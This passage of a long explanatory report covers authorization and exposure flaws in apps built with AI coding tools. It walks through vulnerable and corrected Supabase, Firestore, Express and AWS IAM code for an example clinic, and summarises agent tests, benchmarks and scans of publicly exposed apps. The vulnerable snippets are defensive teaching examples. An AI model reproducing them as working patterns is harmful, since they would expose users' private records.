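Developers have a legitimate reason to use security definer functions. Suppose patients can share a booking with a relative. The policy on appointments checks a table of shares to see who may read the booking, while the policy on shares checks appointments to see who owns it. Each lookup triggers the other, and PostgreSQL stops with an "infinite recursion" error. Supabase's solution is to read one of the tables through a security definer function, which doesn't trigger that table's policies. The function must therefore filter the results itself, returning only the bookings shared with the person asking. If a developer or an agent copies the solution but forgets the filter, the error disappears and the sharing page works, but relatives may see bookings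 that nobody shared with them.

Supabase says never to put a security definer function in a schema that the web API exposes, because outside users could call it directly and it would run with its owner's rights. Supabase's example puts the function in a private schema, removes the general permission to run it, and grants that permission only to logged-in users.

### Firebase rules that stay in test mode

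Firebase apps can have the same faults, although their Security Rules use a different language. When a developer creates a database in Firestore, one of Firebase's data stores, they can choose to start in test mode. The generated rules let anyone read and write everything until a set date, normally 30 days ahead:

```
match /{document=**} {
  allow read, write: if request.time < timestamp.date(2027, 1, 4);
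}
```

This lets the developer build the first screens without writing access rules. If the clinic opened its app to patients during those 30 days, a stranger could read, change or delete every booking. After the expiry date, the rule blocks all requests and the app stops working. A developer who doesn't know why may enter a later date, or replace the condition with `true`, which never expires.

Another common change is to require a login, with the condition `request.auth != null`. As on Supabase, this lets every patient read every booking. For reading, the clinic needs a rule on its collection of appointments that compares the owner with the user:

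```
match /appointments/{booking} {
  allow read: if request.auth != null
    && request.auth.uid == resource.data.patientId;
}
```

The developer must also delete the test rule. Firestore allows a request if any matching rule allows it, so adding a strict rule beside an open one does not restrict access, just as in PostgreSQL.

A login requirement gives little protection when anyone can get a login. 404 Media's *App for Quitting Porn Leaked Users' Masturbation Habits* describes a Firebase misconfiguration that let outsiders make themselves "authenticated" users and reach an app's stored data. The researcher who found it said he could access information on more than 600,000 users, about 100,000 of whom identified as minors. The app's creator denied that the app had exposed any data and suggested the researcher could have faked the records. The case is evidence about a risk in Firebase, not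 about AI-written code.

### An exam app with its check reversed

In February 2026, the tech entrepreneur Taimur Khan reported 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical, in an exam and course app built with Lovable. Lovable was featuring the app on its Discover page, where it had more than 100,000 views. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, the app exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts, some from UC Berkeley and UC Davis. Some users were probably minors.

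The most serious fault was a reversed check. TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* quotes Khan's explanation: "if you're a logged-in user, deny access". Visitors who had not logged in could view all the user data, delete accounts, change credit balances, send bulk emails and grade students' submissions. In the terms used here, the fault was in authorization, because the check could tell logged-in users from anonymous visitors but admitted the wrong group. The Next Web calls it inverted authentication logic.

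An app that shut out every logged-in user would fail its first test. The reversed check therefore probably guarded operations that ordinary users seldom perform, such as deleting accounts, though neither article explains how it escaped notice. In the clinic, a similar fault might sit in a database function that lets staff delete a patient's account:

```
if auth.uid() is not null then
  raise exception 'Access denied';
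end if;
```

The code looks like a normal access check, with a test of the user's identity followed by a refusal. A reviewer skimming it, or a scanner that only looks for a check, could accept it. Khan thought a proper review would have caught the mistake. Testing whether the code refused a single request from a logged-out browser would also have revealed it.

Correcting the reversal alone would not be enough. With `is null` in place of `is not null`, the function would refuse strangers but let any patient delete any other patient's account. It has to test for the particular role that may delete accounts:

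```
if not exists (
  select 1 from public.profiles
  where id = auth.uid() and role = 'manager') then
  raise exception 'Access denied';
end if;
```

Khan reported his findings through Lovable's support channel, and The Next Web writes that the company closed his ticket without responding. A Lovable spokesperson later said that every project includes a free security scan before publishing. The company lets developers decide whether to act on the results.

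## Missing ownership and role checks in server code

Suppose the clinic had built its booking app the older way, with its own server between the browser and the database. The server's code would then have to decide who can access which data. Programmers call a function that answers one kind of request a handler, and the address it responds to a route. A small app might have ten routes and a large one several hundred, and every route that handles private data needs its own access decision.

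### What a handler has to check

To return a booking safely, a handler identifies the caller, loads the booking, compares the booking's owner or the caller's role with the clinic's rules, and only then answers. The shortest version that works skips the first and third steps. Here it is in JavaScript, using the common web framework Express:

```
app.get("/api/appointments/:id", async (req, res) => {
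  const booking = await db.findAppointment(req.params.id);
  res.json(booking);
});
```

The `:id` in the route is the number of the requested booking. The handler looks up that booking and sends it back. The page works for patients and receptionists, but anyone else on the internet can use it too, because the code doesn't check who sent the request.

If the manager then asks an AI tool to "add a login", the tool may change only the first line:

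```
app.get("/api/appointments/:id", requireLogin, async (req, res) => {
```

Express now runs a function named `requireLogin` before the handler. It verifies the caller's token, finds the user in the clinic's records and stores the result in `req.user`. It refuses requests without a valid token, so strangers can no longer read bookings. But a logged-in patient can still read someone else's booking by requesting its number, because the handler never checks the booking against `req.user`.

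The corrected handler does:

```
app.get("/api/appointments/:id", requireLogin, async (req, res) => {
  const booking = await db.findAppointment(req.params.id);
  const allowed = booking && (booking.patientId === req.user.id
    || req.user.role === "receptionist");
  if (!allowed) return res.status(404).end();
  res.json(booking);
});
```

The route returns the same 404 "not found" response whether the booking is missing or belongs to another patient, so nobody can use it to learn which booking numbers exist. The role has to come from the clinic's own records. If `requireLogin` took it from a cookie, this check would be as weak as the one in MITRE's medical-records example.

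The table shows who gets a booking under four sets of checks.

| Checks in the handler | Stranger | Patient, own booking | Patient, someone else's booking | Receptionist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gets it | Gets it | Gets it | Gets it |
| Login | Refused | Gets it | Gets it | Gets it |
| Login and owner | Refused | Gets it | Refused | Refused |
| Login, and either owner or receptionist | Refused | Gets it | Refused | Gets it |

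Only the third handler would bring complaints, and it leaks nothing.

An app can easily check ownership on one route and fail to check it on the next. If the page that lists a patient's bookings doesn't filter them by patient, it will visibly show other people's visits. The route that opens a single booking looks correct with or without an ownership check. *ABSENTIA* (2026), a paper on finding such flaws with AI agents, points out that each application has its own policy on who may access which record, so a rule written in advance for one doesn't carry over to another.

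Some apps have the right rule but apply it only in the browser. The clinic's page might hide the "Cancel" button on other patients' bookings while the server cancels any booking on request. Like leaving the role field off the profile page, this protects nothing, because users can send the request with other software. A less obvious version of this mistake occurs when the server believes what the browser tells it about the user. This line adds a booking:

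```
await db.addAppointment({
  patientId: req.body.patientId, date: req.body.date });
```

The clinic's form always fills in the patient's own number, so every test with the form passes. Another program could send a different patient's number and make a booking in that patient's name. The server already has the logged-in user's ID in `req.user.id`, so the line should use that and ignore the number in the request. Receptionists, who book on behalf of others, then need a separate path that checks their role.

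### Three tests of coding agents

Published incidents include only the failures, so it is hard to tell from them how often agents make these mistakes. Three security firms have instead had agents build apps and then examined the results. All three sell products that find such flaws.

DryRun Security, which makes an automated code reviewer, published its test in March 2026. Claude Code (running Sonnet 4.6), OpenAI's Codex (GPT 5.2) and Google's Gemini (2.5 Pro) each built two apps. One tracked children's allergies and family contacts, and the other was a racing game with player accounts and high scores. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports that the product descriptions were realistic and that the prompts contained no security guidance. The agents added features in pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review), and DryRun's tool scanned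 each one.

DryRun counted 143 security issues of all kinds, and 26 of the 30 pull requests had at least one. All three agents produced broken access control in both apps. The flaw was usually a sensitive or destructive operation on a route that required no login, as in the clinic's first handler. At the end of the project, Claude's version of the game still had one such route from the first pull request and a missing ownership check from the second.

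The finished apps had fewer issues than the total of 143 might suggest.

| Issues of all kinds | At the start | Claude, final | Codex, final | Gemini, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family web app | 9 | 13 | 8 | 11 |
| Racing game | 0 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The final scans list 53 issues, some of which may have been in the web app's starting code. DryRun ran 38 scans, which is consistent with 30 of pull requests, two at the start and six at the end. If so, the total across all scans may count an issue twice when it appeared in both a pull request and a final scan. The agents' ranking also depends on which findings are counted. Gemini's game ended with the most high-severity findings of the three games, but according to DryRun's announcement, as reported in TechIntelPro's *DryRun Security Research* (2026), Claude left the most unresolved high-severity flaws overall.

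Some checks existed in the code but did not run everywhere they were needed. The game used WebSockets, connections that stay open so that the server can send updates without waiting for a request. At the clinic, a WebSocket could keep the reception desk's calendar current. It begins as an ordinary web request, which the server then "upgrades". All three agents wrote a correct login check for ordinary requests but failed to attach it to the upgrade, so every finished game accepted WebSocket connections from users who had not logged in. A reviewer who read only the login check would have missed this flaw. The games also accepted scores, balances and unlocked items from the browser without checking them on the server.

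Tenzai, a security startup, had run a similar test in December 2025 with five agents: Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin. Each built the same three apps from identical prompts. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 apps, while Tenzai's abstract for a talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026) gives 70. Tenzai combined several code scanners with AI agents that attacked the apps, and people verified every finding, so its count is more trustworthy than the output of a single scanner.

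None of the 15 apps had an exploitable flaw that allowed SQL injection or cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser. Tenzai attributes this to the standard defenses against these attacks, which the agents used consistently. Authorization has no such standard defense, and improper authorization on APIs, the routes that programs call for data, was among the most common problems. The agents handled basic rules reasonably well but struggled with more complex ones, even though the prompts described them in detail. At least in Tenzai's apps, then, rules missing from the prompt can't fully explain the authorization failures.

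21CTO's *Do AI Coding Agents Introduce Critical Security Flaws?* reproduces one of the flaws, a handler that Claude wrote to delete products from an online shop. Transferred to the clinic, it would look like this:

```
app.delete("/api/appointments/:id", readLogin, async (req, res) => {
  const booking = await db.findAppointment(req.params.id);
  if (req.user) {
    const allowed = booking.patientId === req.user.id
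      || req.user.role === "receptionist";
    if (!allowed) return res.status(403).end();
  }
  await db.deleteAppointment(booking.id);
  res.status(204).end();
});
```

`readLogin` identifies callers who have a token but, unlike `requireLogin`, also lets through callers who don't. The ownership rule is correct, but it sits inside `if (req.user)`, so it applies only to people who have logged in. A stranger can therefore delete all 1,000 bookings, even though a logged-in patient can't delete another patient's. Logging in as a second patient exposes most missing ownership checks, but here the app correctly refuses the second patient, so the developer also has to try the request while logged out. The clinic can fix the handler by replacing `readLogin` with `requireLogin`, which makes the `if (req.user)` test unnecessary.

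According to 21CTO, each agent's code had a similar number of flaws, but only the code from Claude, Devin and Codex had flaws that Tenzai rated as severe. Tenzai researcher Ori David declined to pick a best agent, telling Holmes and McLaughlin in *Anthropic and OpenAI's Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws* that "all of them do a pretty bad job."

### Few missing checks in small apps

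The security firm Theori tested AI-built apps with its scanner, Xint, and reported the results in *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* (2026). Injection flaws and missing ownership checks were much rarer than its researchers expected; they had assumed the apps would be full of both. In straightforward cases, such as stopping one user from editing another's post, the models consistently added the right check.

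The researchers scanned 27 small apps that five models from Anthropic and OpenAI had written from scratch. Some were URL shorteners built from a careful specification, and others were message boards built from a casual request with no security guidance. The 28th app was Gnuboard7, a much larger, established PHP message-board system that an AI had redesigned at the researchers' request to make it more secure.

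| Verified findings | 27 small apps | Gnuboard7 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 196 | 238 |
| Authorization, including missing ownership checks | 22 (11%) | 66 (28%) |
| Authentication | 12 (6%) | 4 (2%) |
| Overloading the server | 71 (36%) | 22 (9%) |

Authorization problems accounted for only two of the 23 critical findings in the small apps, but they were the largest class in Gnuboard7. In the report's example, a user who manages board X but not board Y can still edit board Y.

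The clinic would meet this problem if it opened a second site, with receptionists who should see only their own site's bookings. The condition `req.user.role === "receptionist"` is true at both sites. The handler needs to know where the person works and where the visit takes place:

```
const allowed = booking.patientId === req.user.id
  || await db.isReceptionistAt(req.user.id, booking.siteId);
```

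Every other handler that admits receptionists needs the same change. If the developer or an agent updates only 19 of 20 handlers, the last one still admits receptionists from the wrong site, and its role check makes it look protected.

Theori hypothesizes that an ownership check is easy to write because it concerns one place in the code, whereas a rule in a big app has to hold across hundreds of routes. Part of the effect would appear even if the model were equally reliable on every route. If it writes the right check on 99% of routes and its mistakes are independent, an app with 10 routes has about a 90% chance (0.99^10) of having no faulty routes. With 300 routes, the chance falls to about 5%, and the app has three faulty routes on average.

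Size alone would raise all kinds of findings about equally, though, and Gnuboard7 had about 33 times as many findings overall as the average small app but 81 times as many in authorization. This fits the idea that complicated permissions are harder to get right, but authorization was not the only class to grow faster than the total. Another class, which in Gnuboard7 covers ways to make the server open files or addresses it shouldn't, grew even faster, from 10 findings in the small apps to 44. Gnuboard7 is also only one app, and it differs from the others in language, history and purpose. Some of its flaws may be older than the AI's changes.

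Theori's report calls its 434 findings "verified" and in one place describes them as proven exploitable, but its list of caveats says the researchers checked them against the source code and did not run live attacks.

### Why the results differ

DryRun found broken access control in every app it examined, while Theori found little of it in small apps. The results differ partly because DryRun reported whether each app had any access fault, whereas Theori reported the share of all findings that concerned authorization. That share is low partly because the scanner also found many ways to overload the servers. Theori still had 22 authorization findings in 27 small apps, nearly one per app, so many of those apps could also have failed DryRun's yes-or-no test.

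The categories also differ. DryRun counted routes without a login check as broken access control, while Theori had a separate class for authentication failures and may have put some of those routes there. Adding that whole class to Theori's authorization findings would raise their share in the small apps from 11% to 17%.

The tasks probably matter more. A simple message board has one obvious rule, that people may edit only their own posts, and seldom needs another. Tenzai's shop had sellers who could delete only their own products and administrators who could delete any. DryRun's family app had invitations and several ways to log in, and its game had two kinds of connection. DryRun's agents also added features step by step, so there were more chances that a check written early would not cover a route added later.

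Newer models may explain some of Theori's better results, since its test included Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, none of which DryRun used. But both firms tested Sonnet 4.6, so the difference can't all be due to model age. Theori warns that it had too few apps per model for reliable comparisons. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

The tests suggest that by 2026 agents usually wrote an ordinary ownership check when an app clearly needed one. They were less reliable when access depended on a role in a particular place, when a route was outside the code that the check covered, or when the caller had not logged in. No firm gave the same tasks to human programmers, so the tests can't show whether people would have done better. Apart from Gnuboard7, the agents built these apps only for testing, whereas Deng and colleagues audited deployed apps.

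### Benchmarks of generated back ends

Benchmarks could give more comparable figures because every model gets the same tasks and tests, but few report authorization separately.

In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to write back ends, the server side of an app, for 28 scenarios in 14 web frameworks. They tested whether each program worked, then attacked it with exploits written by security experts. A successful attack is strong evidence of a flaw because it doesn't rely on a scanner to identify one. The best model produced working programs in about 60% of the tasks, and the highest rate for programs that also withstood the attacks was 35%. About half of the working programs were exploitable.

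Ten of the 28 scenarios, including a shopping cart and a store for users' secrets, test for improper access control or incorrect authorization. BaxBench labels each exploit by type of weakness, but a program fails its main score if any exploit succeeds. A program that protects every user's data but mishandles a malformed request therefore gets the same result as one that exposes all of it to everyone. The scenarios also average two routes and have at most five, so they resemble Theori's small apps more than Gnuboard7.

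Models have since become much better at making these programs work. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a run of the 28 scenarios with the Python framework FastAPI and no security instructions. The run produced 26 working programs, and at least one attack succeeded against nine of them (35%). The improvement on the 2025 figures is only approximate, because models handle popular frameworks such as FastAPI relatively well.

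A program that passes BaxBench may still be insecure. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) used language models to write new exploits for the same scenarios, and these flagged more programs as insecure than the experts' exploits had. In 11 scenarios, the new exploits tested for the same weakness more thoroughly. A manual review of all 71 found only one unsound exploit, so false alarms are unlikely to explain much of the difference.

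*BackendForge* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring authorization in realistic apps. Its 56 tasks are based on real open-source programs, such as a forum, a password manager and several online shops, and average about 42 operations each. The model gets a written specification that covers roles and ownership rules, and it can run and test its own code. It succeeds at a task only if the finished service passes every hidden test. Of the 7,250 tests in the basic set, 1,041 (14.4%) concern authorization.

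The researchers then looked for gaps in the basic tests. They had a reference version of each service, written by an AI agent and repaired until it passed all the basic tests. A second agent proposed harder tests, and the researchers kept a test only if the reference version failed it and the specification clearly supported it. They added 640 tests, of which 191 (29.8%) covered authorization, the largest category. Services that had passed every basic authorization test therefore still broke written access rules. Several tests may concern the same bug, so there could be fewer than 191 separate authorization faults.

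With the added tests, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 55.4% to 28.6% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 58.9% to 17.9%. These rates reflect more than authorization, since a service has to pass about 140 tests on average and a single wrong error code can make it fail. Input validation errors caused the most failures across the models, but authorization was also a substantial cause. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, had 79 authorization failures and 91 validation failures.

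*SusVibes*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, asks agents to add features to existing codebases. The agent with the highest functional score solved 57% of the tasks correctly but only 11.8% both correctly and securely. The scores combine 79 kinds of weakness, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from access control.

BackendForge adds to Tenzai's finding because it also gave the models written access rules. A clear specification doesn't guarantee that the code will follow it everywhere, but it lets a tester check the code against the rules, which isn't possible when nobody has decided what they should be.

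### Sound controls around a wrong decision

In July 2026 the security company Sygnia described a flaw in an application that a financial firm had built largely with Claude. The firm managed $2 billion in client assets, according to *Sygnia finds AI onboarding flaw exposing client data* (Tarre, 2026). New customers used the application to submit identity documents and payment details. Many stopped partway and came back before they had an account or password, so the application needed a way to restore their progress without a login.

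Claude designed a system of temporary access tokens for this purpose. The Next Web's *The AI wrote every security control. It skipped the question underneath* lists the system's protections: tokens that expired, limits on repeated requests, audit logs and detection of suspicious activity. But a visitor could get a token just by supplying the applicant's identifier, a long code that marks a record in the database. Anyone with another applicant's identifier could read that person's financial details and Social Security number, and the records of any co-applicants.

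If the clinic let new patients return to a half-finished registration form, the same mistake might look like this:

```
app.post("/api/resume", limitRequests, async (req, res) => {
  const form = await db.findRegistration(req.body.formId);
  const token = issueToken(form.id, { expiresIn: "15m" });
  await audit.log("token issued", form.id);
  res.json({ token });
});
```

The handler's rate limit, the token's 15-minute expiry and the log of every token don't establish that the caller is the patient who began the form. Long random identifiers are hard to guess, but software doesn't treat them as passwords, and they can end up in links, logs and support emails.

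A later ownership check would not help, because the form does belong to the patient named in the token. The server has already misidentified the caller. The fault is therefore in authentication, although the result looks the same as a missing ownership check, with one person reading another's record.

The clinic could send a one-time code to the phone number on the form and issue a token only to someone who enters it:

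```
const proven = form && await codes.verify(form.id, req.body.code);
if (!proven) return res.status(403).end();
```

These lines belong just before the line that issues the token. They require proof through a phone that the patient presumably controls, and having the identifier does not provide that proof.

Sygnia says a language model found the flaw when its testers used it to look for misplaced trust in the code. Outsiders can't verify the details because the firm has not named its client, and it announced a testing service for AI-built applications when it reported the flaw. The mechanism is still plausible. It differs from the failures in the other tests because each control worked, so a reviewer with a checklist of controls could have approved them all.

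Sygnia advises stating the missing decision when requesting the code. A request for "temporary access tokens for applicants" leaves it to the model to determine what counts as proof. A safer request would specify that identifiers are not secrets, that applicants must independently prove control before receiving a token, and that the tests must include a failed attempt by one applicant to access another's record.

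## Public-by-default hosting and overly broad cloud permissions

An app's database rules and server code matter only once someone can reach the app, and the hosting service controls who can. If the app runs in a cloud account, that account's permissions also determine what its server may do to the clinic's files and machines.

### What a visibility setting does

An app builder usually hosts the apps it generates. When the customer clicks "Publish", the builder gives the app a web address and applies a visibility setting, which might limit access to the owner or invited people, or open the app to everyone. The builder's servers check this setting before they send any part of the app. If only invited people have access, a stranger who opens the address gets a login page or an error, and the app's own code never runs.

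Suppose the clinic's manager makes a second app, a waiting list with the names, phone numbers and complaints of 60 patients. Only the receptionists will use it, so the manager doesn't ask for a login. That is reasonable if only invited people can open the app. But if the app builder preselects public access and the manager doesn't change it, the waiting list becomes a public website. Nobody notices, because the receptionists can open it as expected.

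The booking app has to be public because patients need to reach its login page, so whether a public setting does harm depends on the app's own checks.

| Visibility setting | App with no checks of its own | App with correct login and ownership checks |
|---|---|---|
| Invited people | Invited people see everything | Invited people see what the rules allow |
| Everyone | Everyone sees everything | Strangers see a login page, and users see what the rules allow |

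The setting protects only what the builder serves. If the waiting list is stored in a separate Supabase database, requests sent directly to that database bypass the setting. A receptionist who leaves the clinic and loses the invitation may still have the database's address and public client key. Without row-level security, these would be enough to read the list.

Search engines can list any page they can find and open without a login, so an internal tool hosted publicly may appear in search results.

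### Red Access and the figure of 40%

In May 2026 the Israeli security firm Red Access reported about 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*. The firm found the assets while researching "shadow AI", employees' unauthorized use of AI tools, for its customers. Its researchers said some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed the setting, and Google and other search engines had indexed many of them.

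Axios verified several cases itself. One app showed which ships were due at which ports, another described a health company's active clinical trials in the UK, and a third held a Brazilian bank's internal financial information. Red Access also described a hospital app with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. Its chief executive, Dor Zvi, doubts that training users will solve the problem. He told Axios that his mother builds apps with Lovable, and "I don't think she will think about role-based access."

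Other reports say that 40% of the apps exposed sensitive data, counting only the apps with almost no security rather than all the apps that Red Access found. Futurism's *Open Door Policy*, which summarizes a WIRED story on the research, writes that 5,000 apps had virtually no security and that "a full 40 percent" exposed such data. PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, which draws on the same story, gives the underlying counts. More than 5,000 apps had essentially no authentication or other security controls, and close to 2,000 of those appeared to expose private data. Those 2,000 apps are about 0.5% of the 380,000 public assets.

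Reports differ on what the figure of 5,000 counts. Axios and Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* (2026) describe 5,000 apps with sensitive corporate data, while PPC Land describes 5,000 apps without controls, fewer than half of which seemed to hold anything private. The number of harmful exposures could therefore be closer to 2,000 or to 5,000. Dividing either number by the 380,000 total would not give a failure rate for AI-built apps, because that total excludes all private apps and includes many that their owners meant to publish.

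The platforms disputed the findings, partly because they couldn't check them. Lovable said it was still investigating, but that the report it received contained no web addresses or technical details. Base44 said Red Access had deliberately withheld the addresses, and that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said Red Access gave his company only 24 hours before going to the press and no list of affected users. He added that Replit's users choose whether an app is public and can change the setting with one click. Netlify did not respond. Some of the apps Axios had viewed were no longer accessible by the time it published.

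As Masad and Base44 say, a public app is not in itself a security flaw. But the clinic's manager can make the one click that would make the waiting list private only if they know it is public.

### Apps built with Grok

On November 10, 2026, the security company Claroc published a more precise count of apps built with Grok, the AI assistant made by SpaceXSI, formerly xAI. Grok can turn a typed description into a working app and publish it from the same chat. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* that Claroc, which sells security services for AI-built apps, tried 43,551 addresses and found 37,571 live apps. Claroc loaded each app's first page without signing in.

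| Claroc's findings | Apps |
|---|---|
| Live apps | 37,571 |
| Required a sign-in | 1,993 (5.3%) |
| Opened without a sign-in | 35,578 (94.7%) |
| Open, with internal or personal data (estimate) | About 1 in 10 |
| Open, with private data (estimate) | 650 to 800 |
| Open, with material rated high or critical in severity (estimate) | About 2% |

Most of the open apps were games, calculators and landing pages. The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026) lists some of the others, including a hospital group's directory of more than 3,500 employees and an intensive-care briefing on a single patient. A contractor's timesheet app had every employee's password in plain text in its code. Employees of SpaceXSI and the social network X had built 24 of the open apps, including a sales map of 594 accounts. Claroc also identified internal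 data from 30 other organizations, six of them in the Fortune 500.

An app stayed private until its creator clicked "Publish". The next screen offered "Anyone with the link", "Invited users" and "Only you", and in Claroc's paid account it preselected "Anyone with the link". SpaceXAI's launch announcement, *Grok Build on web and mobile* (2026), shows the same choice in its picture of the publishing screen. It lists "anyone with the link" and "the whole internet" as separate options, so a customer might reasonably think a link was fairly private.

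A link keeps strangers out only while its address stays secret. Grok suggests four random words for each app's name, which are hard to guess, but it puts the name in the host part of the address, before the first slash. A visitor's device has to look up that host in DNS, the internet's address directory, to open the app. Some services keep searchable records of these lookups, so outsiders can learn the address without being sent the link. The part after the host doesn't appear in DNS, but people can still forward it and search engines can index it. Internal data needs a setting that blocks strangers even when they have the full address.

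Other companies had chosen stricter settings or switched to them. When Claroc's researchers shared an app made with ChatGPT's builder, the access setting was "Only me" until they changed it. In October 2026, another AI service, Muse, disabled sharing after a researcher reported that DNS records revealed some of its shared addresses.

SpaceXSI replied that publishing takes several deliberate steps and that its employees' accounts default to "Only you". The German trade report *Grok Build* (KIberblick, 2026) says Claroc answered that extra clicks protect nothing if public access is preselected at the end. SpaceXSI took down the 24 staff apps but left other users' apps open. Radar Digital's *Grok* (2026) found no confirmation of a general change to the publishing settings as of November 12. Claroc first contacted SpaceXSI on November 8, two days before publishing, whereas Palmer and Low had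 given Lovable 45 days.

The 94.7% figure doesn't measure the effect of the default. Someone who makes a game usually wants strangers to play it and would have chosen public access anyway. The default also may not explain the 24 staff apps, since SpaceXSI says that employees start with a private setting. Those employees may have changed it, used personal accounts or published before the private setting applied. Measuring the default's effect would require comparing similar users who were given different defaults.

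Claroc tested only whether each page opened, whereas Palmer and Low queried the databases behind Lovable apps. To find out what protection Grok adds inside an app, Claroc's researchers built two apps of their own with invented data and kept the preselected setting. One was a contact list. Grok gave it a database but no sign-in, so any visitor could add a row. The other was a customer list for a sales team of four. Grok added buttons to sign in with Google or X, but someone signed in with an uninvited Google account could still read, edit and delete customer records.

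The sign-in failed because Grok's code added each person to the team before checking whether they belonged to it. In the clinic's waiting list, the same mistake might look like this:

```
await team.add(req.user.id);
const member = await team.has(req.user.id);
if (!member) return res.status(403).end();
```

The check on the last two lines is correct but always passes, because the first line has just made the caller a member. The clinic should delete that line and let only the manager add members. The "Invited users" setting would probably have hidden this mistake by preventing strangers from reaching the code, but any invited person could still have joined a team they didn't belong to.

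### Least privilege in a cloud account

Apps that don't run on a builder's own hosting often run in an account with a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Suppose the clinic's server keeps scanned referral letters in a bucket, AWS's name for a storage container. The server runs under a role, and a policy in AWS's identity and access management system (IAM) states what that role may do. This policy lets the server store and fetch letters:

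```
{ "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "*",
    "Resource": "*" }] }
```

The asterisks are wildcards that stand for every action and every resource. The server can therefore also delete the clinic's databases, read its other buckets and create new administrator accounts. This narrower policy supports the same feature:

```
{ "Version": "2012-10-17",
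  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::clinic-letters/*" }] }
```

The server can now only read and write files in the `clinic-letters` bucket. The remaining asterisk covers all the files in that bucket. Saltzer and Schroeder call this least privilege, meaning that each program and user should have only the permissions their work requires.

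Both policies pass every test of the letters page. As with the clinic's other access rules, only a policy that is too narrow causes a visible error. An overly broad policy doesn't expose the letters by itself, but it increases the damage other flaws can cause. An attacker who took over the server could steal or change letters under either policy, but only the broad one would give them access to the rest of the account.

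A public bucket exposes its data directly. A bucket's policy can specify who may use it, and an asterisk in place of a name admits everyone on the internet. AWS has blocked public access to new buckets by default since April 2023, so a developer or an agent has to remove the block before such a policy works.

### Thin evidence on generated cloud permissions

Developers often describe cloud resources in files, a practice called infrastructure as code, and AI agents now write some of these files. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 pull requests to infrastructure code on GitHub. Excluding those from automation bots, 12.3% of the pull requests contained traces of AI agents. In 2,645 matched pairs, agents and people introduced signs of wasteful configuration at almost the same rate (10.4% and 10.3%), but that comparison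 didn't concern permissions.

In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) had a software engineer describe each of 47 existing IAM policies in loose English. GPT-4 then wrote a policy from each description. The researchers translated both versions into logical formulas and used a solver to look for requests that one version allowed and the other refused. In most cases, each version allowed something that the other didn't. The researchers also read GPT-4's policies and judged them too broad, which they attributed to the imprecise descriptions. When given a structured request, such as `ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/`, the model wrote a more precise policy in most cases.

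This result supports the advice to state exactly who needs what access, but it doesn't give an error rate for current models, since GPT-4 is several generations old. A person given only the loose descriptions might also have guessed wrong. Forty of the reference policies came from forums where AWS users had asked for feedback or help with them, so some may have been faulty.

Newer studies mostly use scanners, which test much more than permissions. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, had seven models write AWS configurations in Terraform, a common language for infrastructure, for 17 tasks. They checked the valid ones with two scanners, Checkov and Trivy. When the prompt didn't mention security, one of the several hundred configurations from all seven models passed Checkov and 11 passed Trivy. When the prompt listed the scanners' rules, the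 best model, a version of Claude Opus, reached 92.5% on Trivy and 23.1% on Checkov.

These pass rates are weak evidence of who could reach the data. Under the most detailed prompts, the checks that failed most often were for event notifications, copies in a second region and network logs. A bucket that only the clinic's server can read fails Checkov if it has no copy in a second region. The tasks covered storage, encryption keys and networks, but had no separate group for IAM roles.

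Scanners can also miss overly broad permissions. In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) had three older models repair Terraform files. They report that nine repairs passed a check but left a wildcard grant in place. This finding needs confirmation because the paper describes the check as a test for wildcards, while Vargas and colleagues list it as a test for network logs.

People grant broad permissions too. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 serverless apps, which consist of small functions that a cloud provider runs on demand. In 88.6% of the apps, all functions shared one set of permissions, and only 6.6% set permissions for each function. Resource definitions in 79.8% of the apps contained wildcards, though a wildcard can be narrow, like the one in the clinic's second policy. The study doesn't separate AI-written policies from others, but it suggests that models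 have many permissive examples to learn from.

For Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, the evidence is thinner still. A Kubernetes role lists operations and the resources they apply to, and wildcards work much as they do in IAM. If the clinic's booking service had a role with wildcards for both, an attacker who took over the service could read the passwords and keys stored for every other service the role covers. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of research, warns that generated Kubernetes files often copy common practice from public code instead of secure baselines, but gives no rate for excessive permissions. *KubeGuard* (2025) instead uses a language model to compare a role with logs of what the software did and remove permissions the software never used. A rarely used permission may not appear in the logs, so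 somebody who knows the software should review the cuts.

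## How many live apps are exposed, and whether AI is the cause

Several groups have scanned live apps and counted those that give their data to anyone who requests it. They report rates from about 5% to 71%, and one company found some kind of flaw in 98% of the apps it scanned. Most of these groups sell security products or reviews, and they counted different faults in different samples of apps.

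### UpGuard's 16,326 readable databases

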